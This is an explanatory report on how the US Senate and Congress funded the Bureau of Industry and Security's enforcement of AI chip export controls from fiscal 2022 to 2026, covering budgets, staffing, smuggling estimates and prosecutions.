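# Senate funding for the enforcement of AI chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

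## How Congress pays for export enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive American goods and enforces the rules on them. It deals mostly with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and since October 2022 it has enforced broad limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress sets the bureau's budget each year in the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, which also funds the FBI, NASA and the census. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, the budget was $235 million. That sum limits how many people can look for smuggled chips but doesn't set the number, because it also pays for the bureau's other work and Congress gives BIS considerable freedom in dividing the money.

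### Licensing and enforcement

Two units carry out the bureau's export control work, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress. Export Administration drafts the regulations and handles export licence applications. Its engineers and analysts review the applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and they processed 37,943 in fiscal 2023. Export Enforcement employs special agents with law enforcement powers, analysts, and officials stationed abroad. They look for goods that were exported without a licence or ended up somewhere the licence did not allow.

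In practice, the licensing and enforcement sides overlap. Licensing engineers help build criminal cases, and enforcement officials visit foreign buyers before BIS grants a licence. The bureau also has a third, newer office, which protects American supply chains from foreign technology, such as Chinese software in cars, and has little to do with exports. All three draw on the same appropriation.

### One shipment, from licence to courtroom

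Suppose a dealer in Texas wants to sell $100 million worth of servers containing controlled AI chips to a data-centre company in Southeast Asia. The dealer must apply for a licence. A licensing officer screens the parties against internal watch lists and refers the application to the three other departments. Each recommends approving, denying or returning the application, and any disagreement goes up through a formal dispute procedure.

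Before deciding on a licence, BIS can order an end-use check. An export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, visits the buyer to find out whether the data centre exists and could plausibly use the number of servers ordered. If the data centre passes, BIS may grant the licence on condition that the servers stay there.

Some months later, an employee of a shipping company tells BIS that half the crates went on to China. Analysts at headquarters compare the tip with available trade and intelligence records, and an officer returns to the site for a second check, called a post-shipment verification, to see whether the servers are there. This check requires an officer within reach. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, published in 2025, counted only 12 officers overseas, in ten cities that included Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. By July 2026 the bureau had 25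 enforcement officials stationed abroad, according to its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Agents based in the United States also travel to places that no resident officer covers. In the fiscal year before the 2025 request, the enforcement unit completed more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries, covering all kinds of controlled items, not only chips.

If the servers are missing, a special agent opens an investigation in the United States into who placed the order, who paid and what the dealer knew. BIS had about 150 of these criminal investigators when it wrote the 2026 request. They work from nine main field offices and a few smaller ones, and some work from FBI offices in other cities. The agent also needs an engineer from the licensing side, who determines whether the item required a licence and explains why the technology matters. Agents use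 that work to obtain warrants and prosecutors use it to file charges, and the engineer may later have to testify. The licensing side had 33 technical staff for this, or roughly one for every five investigators. BIS asked for 19 more to keep the ratio steady as it hired agents, since hiring agents alone would shift the backlog to the technical staff.

BIS can then act on its own, through Commerce Department lawyers, and impose a civil fine or an order that bars the dealer from exporting. The maximum fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony by the official in charge of the enforcement unit. If the whole $100 million sale were unlawful, the maximum would be $200 million. Or the agents can take their evidence to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors decide whether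 to bring criminal charges. Peters cited recent indictments in Texas and Florida over smuggled AI chips as examples. The foreign buyer may be beyond the reach of an American court, but BIS and its partner agencies can still place it on the Entity List, which restricts its access to US exports.

The BIS budget therefore does not pay everyone who works on a criminal case. The US Attorneys' offices, which house the federal prosecutors in each district, received about $2.6 billion in fiscal 2026 from a separate account in the same CJS bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

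### From request to law

The yearly cycle starts with the President's request. For BIS, the request proposes a total, divides it among the bureau's activities and gives the number of positions it would support. Congress can ignore any of it. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $67.7 billion for the whole CJS bill and the Senate committee approved almost $83 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025).

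The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each have a CJS subcommittee that writes its own version of the bill. The Senate subcommittee is chaired by Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, whose name is on the draft for fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, is the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

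Each full committee splits an overall spending total among its twelve subcommittees, and each share, called an "allocation", caps the total spending in that subcommittee's bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the committee's recommendation of $81.06 billion as consistent with the subcommittee's allocation. Once a subcommittee reaches the cap, more money for export agents has to come from something else in the bill, such as prisons, weather satellites or preparations for the 2030 census. BIS received less than 0.3% of the $82.6 billion in the fiscal 2026 law, so doubling its budget would barely change the total, but many other small agencies could make the same argument.

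After the subcommittees, the full committees vote on a bill and then, in principle, each chamber does. The fiscal 2026 bill took a shorter route, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* by the budget tracker fedbudgetguy. The Senate committee approved its version 19 to 10 on 17 July 2025, and the House committee approved its own 34 to 28 on 10 September. The tracker lists no floor vote on either version. On 5 January 2026, negotiators published a single agreed text as part of a package with two other spending bills. The House passed the package 397 to 28, the Senate passed it 82 to 15, and the President signed it on 23 January. A committee's figure for BIS is therefore best read as an opening position in a negotiation.

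The fiscal year was almost four months old by the time of that signature. When no full-year law is ready, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. The current one runs out on 11 December 2026 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Congress finished work on it unusually early, on 1 September (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Lawmakers can write exceptions, known as "anomalies", into a stopgap for particular programmes. Without one, a bureau that expects a large increase keeps spending at the old rate and cannot hire new agents on the basis of a request or a committee bill. A stopgap can also last all year, as in fiscal 2025, when most CJS accounts received their 2024 amounts again.

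### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

The Senate committee posted the text of its fiscal 2027 bill, an explanatory statement and a summary as separate documents (Senate Appropriations Committee (2026)). The bill text becomes law when the President signs it, and an agency that spends against its terms breaks the law. The explanatory statement, or in other years a committee report, contains "report language", which gives reasons, expectations, and instructions that often begin "the Committee directs". Report language is not law. The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that when Congress gives an agency a lump sum, remarks in committee reports about how to spend it do not legally bind the agency. Agencies usually comply anyway, since the same committee will write their next budget.

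The fiscal 2026 law funds all of BIS through one account, "operations and administration". The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), provides $235 million, of which $94 million "shall remain available until expended". Money in an annual spending law normally cannot be used for new commitments after the fiscal year ends, unless the law expressly provides otherwise. Because 40% of its appropriation is free of that deadline, BIS has some protection when hiring or a contract is delayed. It carried about $10 million of unspent money into fiscal 2024 in this way.

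The paragraph also lets BIS buy law enforcement vehicles without regard to the usual price limits, pay medical costs for the families of staff overseas, and make "awards of compensation to informers". The awards need express wording because one of the statutes behind them allows rewards for information about illegal exports only when Congress has specifically provided funds for them. The clause sets no amount and does not oblige BIS to pay anyone. In July 2025 the Senate committee approved an amendment urging BIS to create a reward programme for people who report illegal exports of advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). BIS could lawfully decline to create the programme because the amendment only urged it to do so.

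Fines for export violations do not fund BIS's enforcement work. Federal agencies must generally hand the money they collect to the Treasury, and the BIS paragraph lets the bureau keep only payments for materials and services. Peters told Congress that in fiscal 2025 the enforcement unit cost $87 million and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties. A record settlement may still help BIS argue for more agents.

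The BIS paragraph does not mention chips, AI or China, and it sets no number of agents or overseas officers and no minimum for enforcement. Congress could have included a minimum, as it did in the paragraph just above, on the International Trade Administration, which reserves at least $16.4 million for enforcing duties on unfairly priced or subsidised Chinese imports. A little further down, the act requires the Economic Development Administration to spend its grant money in the amounts listed in a table in the explanatory statement, which makes that table legally binding. The BIS account has no such clause. Section 4 of the act does give the negotiated explanatory statement the same effect as the statement that a House–Senate conference committee would attach to a compromise bill. The explanatory statement therefore carries more weight than either committee's own report, but it does not have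 the force of a statute. The act also sets procedures that agencies must follow before "reprogramming", or moving money from one purpose to another. Within those limits, BIS determines the number of agents through its budget request, its talks with the committees and its own hiring.

### How the bureau divides its money

The bureau's budget request is the best guide to how its single account is divided among three activities. The figures below are for fiscal 2024.

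| Activity | What it pays for | Positions | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management and policy coordination | Leadership, supply-chain security office | 120 | $30.9 million | 16% |
| Export administration | Licensing, regulations, import investigations | 218 | $74.2 million | 39% |
| Export enforcement | Agents, analysts, officers abroad | 247 | $86.0 million | 45% |
| Total | | 585 | $191.0 million | 100% |

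Less than half of the money went to enforcement, and the other two labels, "management" and "export administration," are somewhat misleading. Most of the 120 management positions belong to the supply-chain office, for which BIS allocated 104 positions in fiscal 2023. Export administration includes the staff who investigate whether imports of steel, copper or medicines threaten national security, and these investigations provide the legal basis for tariffs. A rise in the BIS total could therefore go largely to the supply-chain office's work on cars and to tariff investigations. The enforcement line also covers much more than chips, including exports to Russia and American companies' compliance with antiboycott law.

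The split can also change considerably from year to year. Kessler put the enforcement unit at $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, a little over half of the bureau's appropriation. Not all positions are filled; at the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the bureau's 585 positions were vacant. It is also unclear how BIS decides how many positions to request. GAO found that the bureau had not carried out a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016. When GAO asked for the analysis behind a 2024 estimate of the bureau's staffing needs, BIS provided material that did not include the model it had used.

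## From the 2022 chip controls to the flat budgets of 2024 and 2025

Between October 2022 and January 2025, BIS issued four major rounds of controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Each round gave the bureau more goods, countries or companies to check. Over roughly the same period, Congress raised the bureau's budget once, from $141 million in fiscal 2022 to $191 million in fiscal 2023, and then held it there for two more years.

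### More to check

The first round, on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. Until then BIS had no controls on sending China graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, according to a review by the Republican majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024). The new rules also used the "foreign direct product rule", which extends American controls to goods that factories abroad make with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan and sold from Singapore could therefore be BIS's responsibility even if it never passed through an American port.

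BIS expected the October rules to bring at least 1,600 more licence reviews a year, according to *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a 2022 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That would add about 4% to the 41,446 applications the bureau processed in fiscal 2021. The work of catching people who never apply is harder to measure. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while BIS may need years to uncover it.

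In October 2023 BIS tightened the technical limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and extended licence requirements to more than 40 other countries. The rules also covered buyers elsewhere whose parent company was in China, so officials had to find out who owned a data centre as well as where it was. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. The last round, in January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and capped what most countries could buy. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the January rules.

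The same staff enforced the controls on Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS required licences for Russia-bound chips, lasers, sensors and aircraft parts, and it later added thousands of suspected suppliers to the Entity List. Matt Borman, a senior licensing official, said that staff spent 100% of their time on Russia, another 100% on China and another 100% on everything else. Congress provided $22.1 million for temporary staff in a separate Ukraine spending law. BIS could not use that money against Chinese smuggling, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024).

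### The budgets for fiscal 2022 to 2025

| Fiscal year | Request | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $142.4 million | $142.4 million | $141 million |
| 2023 | $199.5 million | $199.6 million | $191 million |
| 2024 | $222.4 million | $191.0 million | $191 million |
| 2025 | $223.4 million | unconfirmed | $191 million |

The 2022 proposals came a year before the chip controls. Patrick Leahy, chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee, released the Senate's version as a draft on 18 October 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2022 Appropriations* (2021). In the accompanying statement, the committee matched the request and directed that the $9.4 million increase cover "adjustments to base", the rising cost of work already under way, and other listed increases. The final law provided slightly less, $141 million, which was $8 million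 more than in 2021, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

For 2023, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $89,000 more than the administration requested. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice*, the committee again cited base costs, along with enforcement against Russia and the bureau's new supply-chain programme. The administration wanted $66 million more than in 2021, and CSIS calculated that $36 million of this was for the supply-chain programme and $23 million made up for inflation since fiscal 2020. That left about $7 million for anything new in export controls. Congress then provided $8.5 million less than the request, so if BIS covered the supply-chain programme and inflation in full, the largest increase of the period added nothing to its capacity to enforce export controls.

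For 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $31.4 million less for BIS than the administration had requested. In *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023), the committee blamed the "strict fiscal limitations" of the Fiscal Responsibility Act, the 2023 deal that raised the federal debt limit and capped spending. Its CJS bill was $12.1 billion below the previous year's level. The House Appropriations Committee also held BIS at its 2023 level. A flat budget was mild compared with the $380 million that the Commerce Department as a whole lost in the final law, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

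For 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $186.7 million for BIS, a cut of $4.3 million and $36.7 million below the request. The Senate committee reported its own bill, *S. 4795* (2024), on 25 July 2024. Neither bill became law, and the full-year stopgap of March 2025 left BIS at $191 million. Both committees used this figure as the 2025 level in comparisons later that year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* and Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*.

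Compared with fiscal 2023, consumer prices averaged about 3% higher in fiscal 2024 and about 6% higher in fiscal 2025. BIS would have needed roughly $202 million in 2025 to buy what $191 million had bought two years earlier, so the flat budget amounted to a cut of about $11 million after inflation. The effective cut was probably a little larger, because salaries are a large part of the bureau's costs and federal pay rose by an average of 5.2% in January 2024 and 2% in January 2025.

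### What the Senate committee told BIS

The passages on BIS in the Senate committee's documents for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2024 contain nothing about China or semiconductors, and no targets for agents, officers abroad or end-use checks. In all three years the committee told BIS to keep teaching exporters, especially small and medium-sized ones, how to comply with the rules. For 2022 and 2023 it also wanted quarterly reports on companies' requests for exemptions from steel and aluminium tariffs. Its support for the supply-chain programme in those two years was the closest it came to addressing China.

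Timing explains part of this. Leahy released the 2022 draft a year before the first chip controls, and the 2023 bill, from July 2022, also predates them. But the 2024 report came nine months after the controls. Elsewhere in that report, the committee proposed almost $11 billion for the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law supporting American chipmaking and research, and described the money as a way to "keep pace with China". The committee therefore treated competition with China as a reason to spend on research and industry, but not on export enforcement.

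The enforcement passage for both 2023 and 2024 concerned Russia, and its wording barely changed. In each year the committee said that its recommendation "fully supports the efforts articulated in the request" against Russian aggression. The committee recommended slightly more than the administration requested for 2023, but 14% less than it requested for 2024.

The Senate's 2022 instructions had little formal weight. In the statement negotiated for the final law, the U.S. Congress' *Division B--Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2022* (2022), lawmakers told agencies to follow the House committee's report but gave the Senate committee's report no similar status.

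### The case for a larger budget

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defence conference that her export control bureau had a budget of about $200 million, the price of a few fighter jets, and urged Congress to fund it "like it needs to be funded". Outside groups had already made similar requests. In *Funding the Bureau of Industry and Security*, Hammond (2023) asked House appropriators for full funding in April 2023 on behalf of the Lincoln Network, a technology policy nonprofit.

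CSIS had reported a year earlier that nearly all of the more than 50 people it interviewed, including current and former officials, were frustrated with the bureau's technology. Analysts relied on web searches and old versions of Excel. The main trade database was so unreliable that the same search, run twice, could return different records. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it.

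CSIS recommended $44.6 million a year in new money: $25 million for data systems and analysts, $18.4 million for 48 enforcement positions, and $1.2 million for secure office space. It wanted to fund both technology and people because better software would identify more suspicious companies, which staff would then have to visit. At CSIS's price of about $383,000 per position, the $11 million BIS had lost to inflation by 2025 would have paid for about 29 enforcement positions.

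The study also predicted that modern software could make analysts five to ten times as productive. That figure deserves some caution because it is a projection and because one of the study's two funders, Accrete AI, sells data-analysis software.

In August 2024, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations inspected BIS's systems and found that every problem CSIS had described remained. The core systems dated from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and in some fields a search for "Inc." could miss a company filed under "Incorporated". Criminal investigators could not search the text inside their own case documents. BIS estimated that fixing these problems would cost $100 million, either at once or over four years.

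The subcommittee's Democratic majority, led by chairman Richard Blumenthal, published these findings in December 2024. The majority concluded that funding for core export control work, adjusted for inflation, had been essentially flat since 2010, while licence applications had roughly doubled since 2012. BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries. Elsewhere it relied on "Sentinel" trips, in which two agents flew in and carried out 25 to 30 checks in a week. The trips had no dedicated budget line, and countries without regular coverage typically received one every two to three years.

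Armenia is an example of this thin coverage. Four American chipmakers exported almost 12 times as much there in 2023 as in 2021, and public reports had identified the country as a route to Russia. BIS carried out five checks related to Russian diversion there in fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined. It carried out none in neighbouring Georgia, another suspected route. Officials told the subcommittee that they could and would do many more checks if they could hire more officers.

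In about a quarter of such checks, BIS either finds a violation or false information, or cannot confirm that the buyer is legitimate. But BIS chooses its targets, presumably starting with the most suspicious, so doubling the number of checks might not double the number of problems found. The investigation is good evidence that BIS was stretched, but it dealt mainly with ordinary chips in Russian weapons, so it is weaker evidence of how many smuggled AI chips a larger staff would catch.

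The subcommittee also identified problems other than funding. BIS had the power to require chip companies to run compliance programmes with specific safeguards, but chose to rely on voluntary guidance. Between fiscal 2022 and May 2024, it reviewed the export control plans of only four semiconductor-related companies. It had also acknowledged that fines needed to be larger, but had not yet raised them.

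### Licensing as the larger fault

Some House Republicans thought that the sales BIS allowed did more harm than the smuggling it missed. According to former officials cited in the House Foreign Affairs Committee review, led by its chairman, Michael McCaul, the bureau's failures came more from its culture than from a lack of authority or resources. They said that BIS, as part of a department that promotes exports, found it hard to refuse them. BIS approved nearly 90% of applications to send controlled goods to China in 2021. Over six months in 2020 and 2021, it approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei and $40 billion for sales to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, although both were on the Entity List.

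Those sums overstate the trade, because a licence sets a limit on sales and companies often sell less. The approvals also predate the October 2022 controls, under which BIS generally presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips to China. The committee's argument is therefore strongest for older and less advanced technology. Refusing more licences also does little to stop smugglers, because they don't apply for them.

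The review's findings on inspections are a harder problem for advocates of more funding, because a larger budget would not change the terms on which BIS can inspect in China. Under a classified 2004 agreement, BIS may keep only one full-time export control officer there. It must request a check within 180 days of shipment, and Chinese authorities can refuse. Between 2016 and 2021 American officials averaged 55 checks a year in China, against about 4,000 active licences. More money could still pay for more checks in the third countries through which smuggled chips travel.

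McCaul's staff did not think BIS was well equipped either, and criticised its outdated computers and shortage of China specialists. A former official recalled having only one colleague proficient in Mandarin. But the staff also faulted BIS for not asking for what it needed, and suggested charging fees for some licences to help pay for enforcement.

House appropriators were less generous, proposing a bill that would have cut BIS's budget by $4.3 million. In July 2024, they accompanied the bill with an instruction to BIS to cancel all licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Wants to Revoke Export Licenses for Huawei, SMIC* (2024).

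### The withheld $20 million

The $191 million for fiscal 2025 included $20 million that Congress had labelled as emergency spending, which does not count against the spending caps. Such money becomes available only if the President agrees with the label. On 24 March 2025 the White House budget office accepted some of the emergency items in the stopgap law but rejected others, including the $20 million for BIS. Senator Patty Murray said this would leave the bureau with $171 million, a cut of 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could See 10.5% Funding Cut in FY 2025, Senator Says* (2025).

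Members of both parties objected, as the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported on 2 April 2025. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, joined Murray, its senior Democrat, in a letter challenging the decision. They were mainly defending Congress's control of spending, and argued that the administration had to follow the law as written. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that the President had to accept all of the emergency money or none of it. Six Senate Democrats, including Van Hollen, focused on BIS and warned that the freeze would weaken enforcement.

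The committees later used $191 million as the 2025 level. Congress provided that amount, but BIS may not have been able to spend all of it. Without the $20 million, its budget would have been worth about $162 million in 2023 prices, 15% less than two years earlier.

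## The fiscal 2026 dispute over how fast to expand enforcement

In 2025 the administration asked Congress to raise the BIS budget by more than half, to $303 million, and planned to spend most of the increase on agents and officers. The House committee proposed the full amount, the Senate committee proposed less than a fifth of the increase, and the final law provided $235 million. By then there was much more evidence of chip smuggling than when the budget stopped growing, but estimates of its scale varied widely.

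### How many chips reached China

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They also estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published their study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, in June 2025.

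Nobody counts smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and ship them to vendors in China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud-computing companies, order large volumes directly from manufacturers and send some of the chips on. The model repeatedly draws a plausible value for each unknown, such as the number of vendors, and records the spread of the results.

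The range is so wide mainly because the model multiplies uncertain numbers. For the reseller route, Grunewald and Fist assumed that 38 to 150 vendors each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 banned chips a month. The low figures give about 7,800 chips a year, and the high ones give 1.8 million. Values nearer the middle, such as 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, give 117,000.

There is stronger evidence for the number of vendors than for how much they sold. The Wall Street Journal had identified about 70 sellers and verified 25 of them, and Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings on three Chinese websites, though some were probably fake. But the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested average sales of only about 200 chips a year per vendor, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would have sold 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much higher sales because journalists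 had also documented single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. That assumption is reasonable, but their median estimate depends heavily on it.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, later gave somewhat higher totals of 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. This estimate is not fully independent, because half of its model uses the CNAS method of counting vendors. The other half starts from indictments and press investigations, then scales them up on the assumption that between 10% and 80% of diversion has come to light.

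Two alleged schemes account for almost 90% of the computing power in the diversion cases Epoch AI lists. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. If smuggling is that concentrated, a few successful investigations could stop more chips than many routine checks. But large schemes may be easier to detect, so the list may overstate the concentration.

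### The 2025 prosecutions and Nvidia's position

On 10 October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of these chips as having reached China.

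In November, prosecutors accused four people of using a Florida front company to buy Nvidia chips and export them illegally, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Chinese firms had wired the company $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that this case involved 400 A100s, an older model. Together, the two cases involved 2,176 chips, less than 2% of CNAS's median estimate for 2024.

FDD also pointed out that Chinese firms operating in the United States can legally buy advanced chips there. To prove an export violation, investigators have to show that someone then shipped the chips abroad or planned to. Agents based in the United States therefore have a larger role than one might expect for a trade that ends overseas.

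Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Grunewald and Fist noted that the company had also said illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Hsu's guilty plea five months later contradicts Huang's claim, but it doesn't show whether the number of chips diverted each year is closer to 10,000 or several hundred thousand.

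Nvidia's own inspections can also fail. Grunewald and Fist describe a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, first reported by The Information, a technology news site. A Malaysian broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a shell company with its own website, then rented space in a data centre to fool any Nvidia inspectors. Some weeks later the chips left for China. An official would have had to visit again after the first inspection to discover this, but BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

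### What the administration wanted to buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* called the requested funding increase the largest in the bureau's history. The request would have increased the bureau's positions from 585 to 830.

| Purpose | New positions | New money |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at home, officers abroad and other enforcement staff | 226 | $106 million |
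| Engineers and other technical staff | 19 | $6 million |
| Total | 245 | $112 million |

The 226 enforcement positions included 193 special agents and 18 officers abroad. The agents would have more than doubled the existing force of about 150, and the officers would have raised the total abroad from 12 to 30. The supply-chain office, which had received much of the 2023 increase, would have received nothing extra. BIS also did not request a separate amount for the rising cost of existing staff, so pay rises would have used up some of the money.

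BIS based its request for more agents on current workloads. Its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each (26 cases plus 19 leads, according to another part of the request), while FBI and Homeland Security agents on similar work typically had 6 to 10. BIS said that 193 more agents would bring its average down to the same range. If all 150 current investigators had 23 cases each, spreading those cases over 343 people would give about ten each, at the top of that range. But BIS also said that heavy workloads kept agents from pursuing many potential violations. New agents would presumably open some of those cases, so the average would probably fall by less.

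Grunewald and Fist supported the increase and argued that it could pay for itself through fines. They calculated that penalties covering about 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would be enough. BIS reported that penalties had averaged $3.3 million per agent per year since 2012, but that average includes a $1.19 billion case against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In the last fiscal year before the request, BIS reported about $11.5 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, or roughly $77,000 per investigator, a small fraction of the $192 million for fiscal 2025. Penalty revenue depends so much on a few large cases that it is a weak basis for a yearly budget.

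The estimated profits from three smuggling cases, about $140 million, were about 1.6 times the entire BIS enforcement budget of $86 million in fiscal 2024. Grunewald and Fist wrote that the profits were more than double the enforcement budget, but they used a figure of $55 million, which matches only the part of enforcement that BIS classifies as defence-related.

### From $303 million to $235 million

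| Stage | BIS | Change from 2025 | Whole CJS bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, July 2025 | $211 million | +10.5% | $79.7 billion |
| House committee, September 2025 | $303 million | +59% | $76.8 billion |
| Law, January 2026 | $235 million | +23% | $78.0 billion |

House appropriators released a draft bill on 14 July 2025 that included the full request. Kessler had told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in June that most of the increase would pay for hundreds of new compliance and enforcement employees, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*. The House Appropriations Committee's report on the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), lists BIS among the committee's funding priorities and describes the bill's few increases as focused on national interests such as countering China.

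The Senate figure came later. When the committee met on 10 July, a dispute over the location of the FBI's headquarters delayed the vote and the release of the bill's text. Moran and Van Hollen told Export Compliance Daily that BIS would get an increase, but neither could remember how much, though Van Hollen called it "a healthy amount." A week later the committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 10. It included $211 million for BIS.

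The Senate committee's figure was $20 million more than the 2025 level. In March, the White House had refused to release the same amount to BIS, but the committee did not link its increase to the withheld money. If BIS had only $171 million to spend in 2025, the Senate's figure was an increase of $40 million (23%) and the House's was an increase of $132 million (77%).

The final law gave BIS $24 million more than the Senate committee had proposed. The two committees had been $92 million apart, so negotiators moved 26% of the way from the Senate's figure to the House's. On the bill's total spending, they moved 59% of the way.

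The Senate Appropriations Committee majority's summary of the law, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, describes the $235 million as money to "enhance enforcement of export controls". Most of the increase went to enforcement. Kessler later put the enforcement unit at $122 million and 299 positions, which is $36 million and 52 positions above the fiscal 2024 level. BIS had asked for 226 new enforcement positions, so it got about a quarter of them.

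### The Senate committee's reasons

The Senate Appropriations Committee gave no specific reason for choosing $211 million. It said in the introduction to its report that it had balanced law enforcement, national security, economic development, research and space exploration "while having limited resources", and that its total was consistent with the subcommittee's allocation.

The ceiling cannot fully explain the figure, since the Senate bill was $2.9 billion larger than the House bill and still gave BIS $92 million less. The committees also differed on the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports. The House committee cut it to $440 million, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *S. 2354* (2025) gave it $605 million. That $165 million difference would have covered the BIS gap.

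The Senate Appropriations Committee also reversed many of the administration's cuts. Its July 2025 summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, presents the bill as a rejection of "steep proposed cuts" to science, competitiveness and public safety. Restoring that money left less for increases, but the committee did not give this as the reason BIS got $211 million.

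The committee complained that the Commerce Department had failed to submit a substantive spending plan for 2025, and in response it limited the department's power to transfer money. The committee did not connect the missing plan to the amount for BIS.

### What the committees told BIS to do

The Senate committee's section on BIS contains eleven items.

| Subject | Instruction | Deadline after enactment |
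|---|---|---|
| Exporter outreach | Keep teaching companies the export rules | None |
| Russia | Report on aligning controls with allies and on a possible ban on exporting tankers and their parts | 180 days |
| Firearms | Give a briefing on the effects of a 2024 licensing rule | 15 days |
| Gene-edited crops | Plan how to protect American plant-breeding technology from forced transfer to China | 180 days |
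| Chinese makers of lidar (laser sensors) | Report on whether they qualify for the Entity List | 180 days |
| Flow cytometers (machines that analyse cells) | Review export limits and give a briefing | 30 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Balance commercial interests with national security | None |
| Connected inverters (devices that link solar panels to the grid) | Report on the risks of foreign equipment | 180 days |
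| Defence procurement agreements | Improve the method for judging their effect on American industry | None |
| Whistleblowers | Report on a possible programme of rewards and protection | 120 days |
| Import tariffs | Report on their effects on defence suppliers | 180 days |

This passage deals directly with China and semiconductors, unlike the committee's passages on BIS for fiscal 2022 to 2024. But only the items on whistleblowers and the AI Diffusion Rule, the near-worldwide licence requirement of January 2025, concern AI chips. The committee noted that the department had withdrawn the rule and emphasised promoting American technology abroad. It set no targets for agents, overseas officers or end-use checks, and did not say how BIS should use the extra $20 million. It asked for six reports or plans and two briefings, mostly on subjects other than chips.

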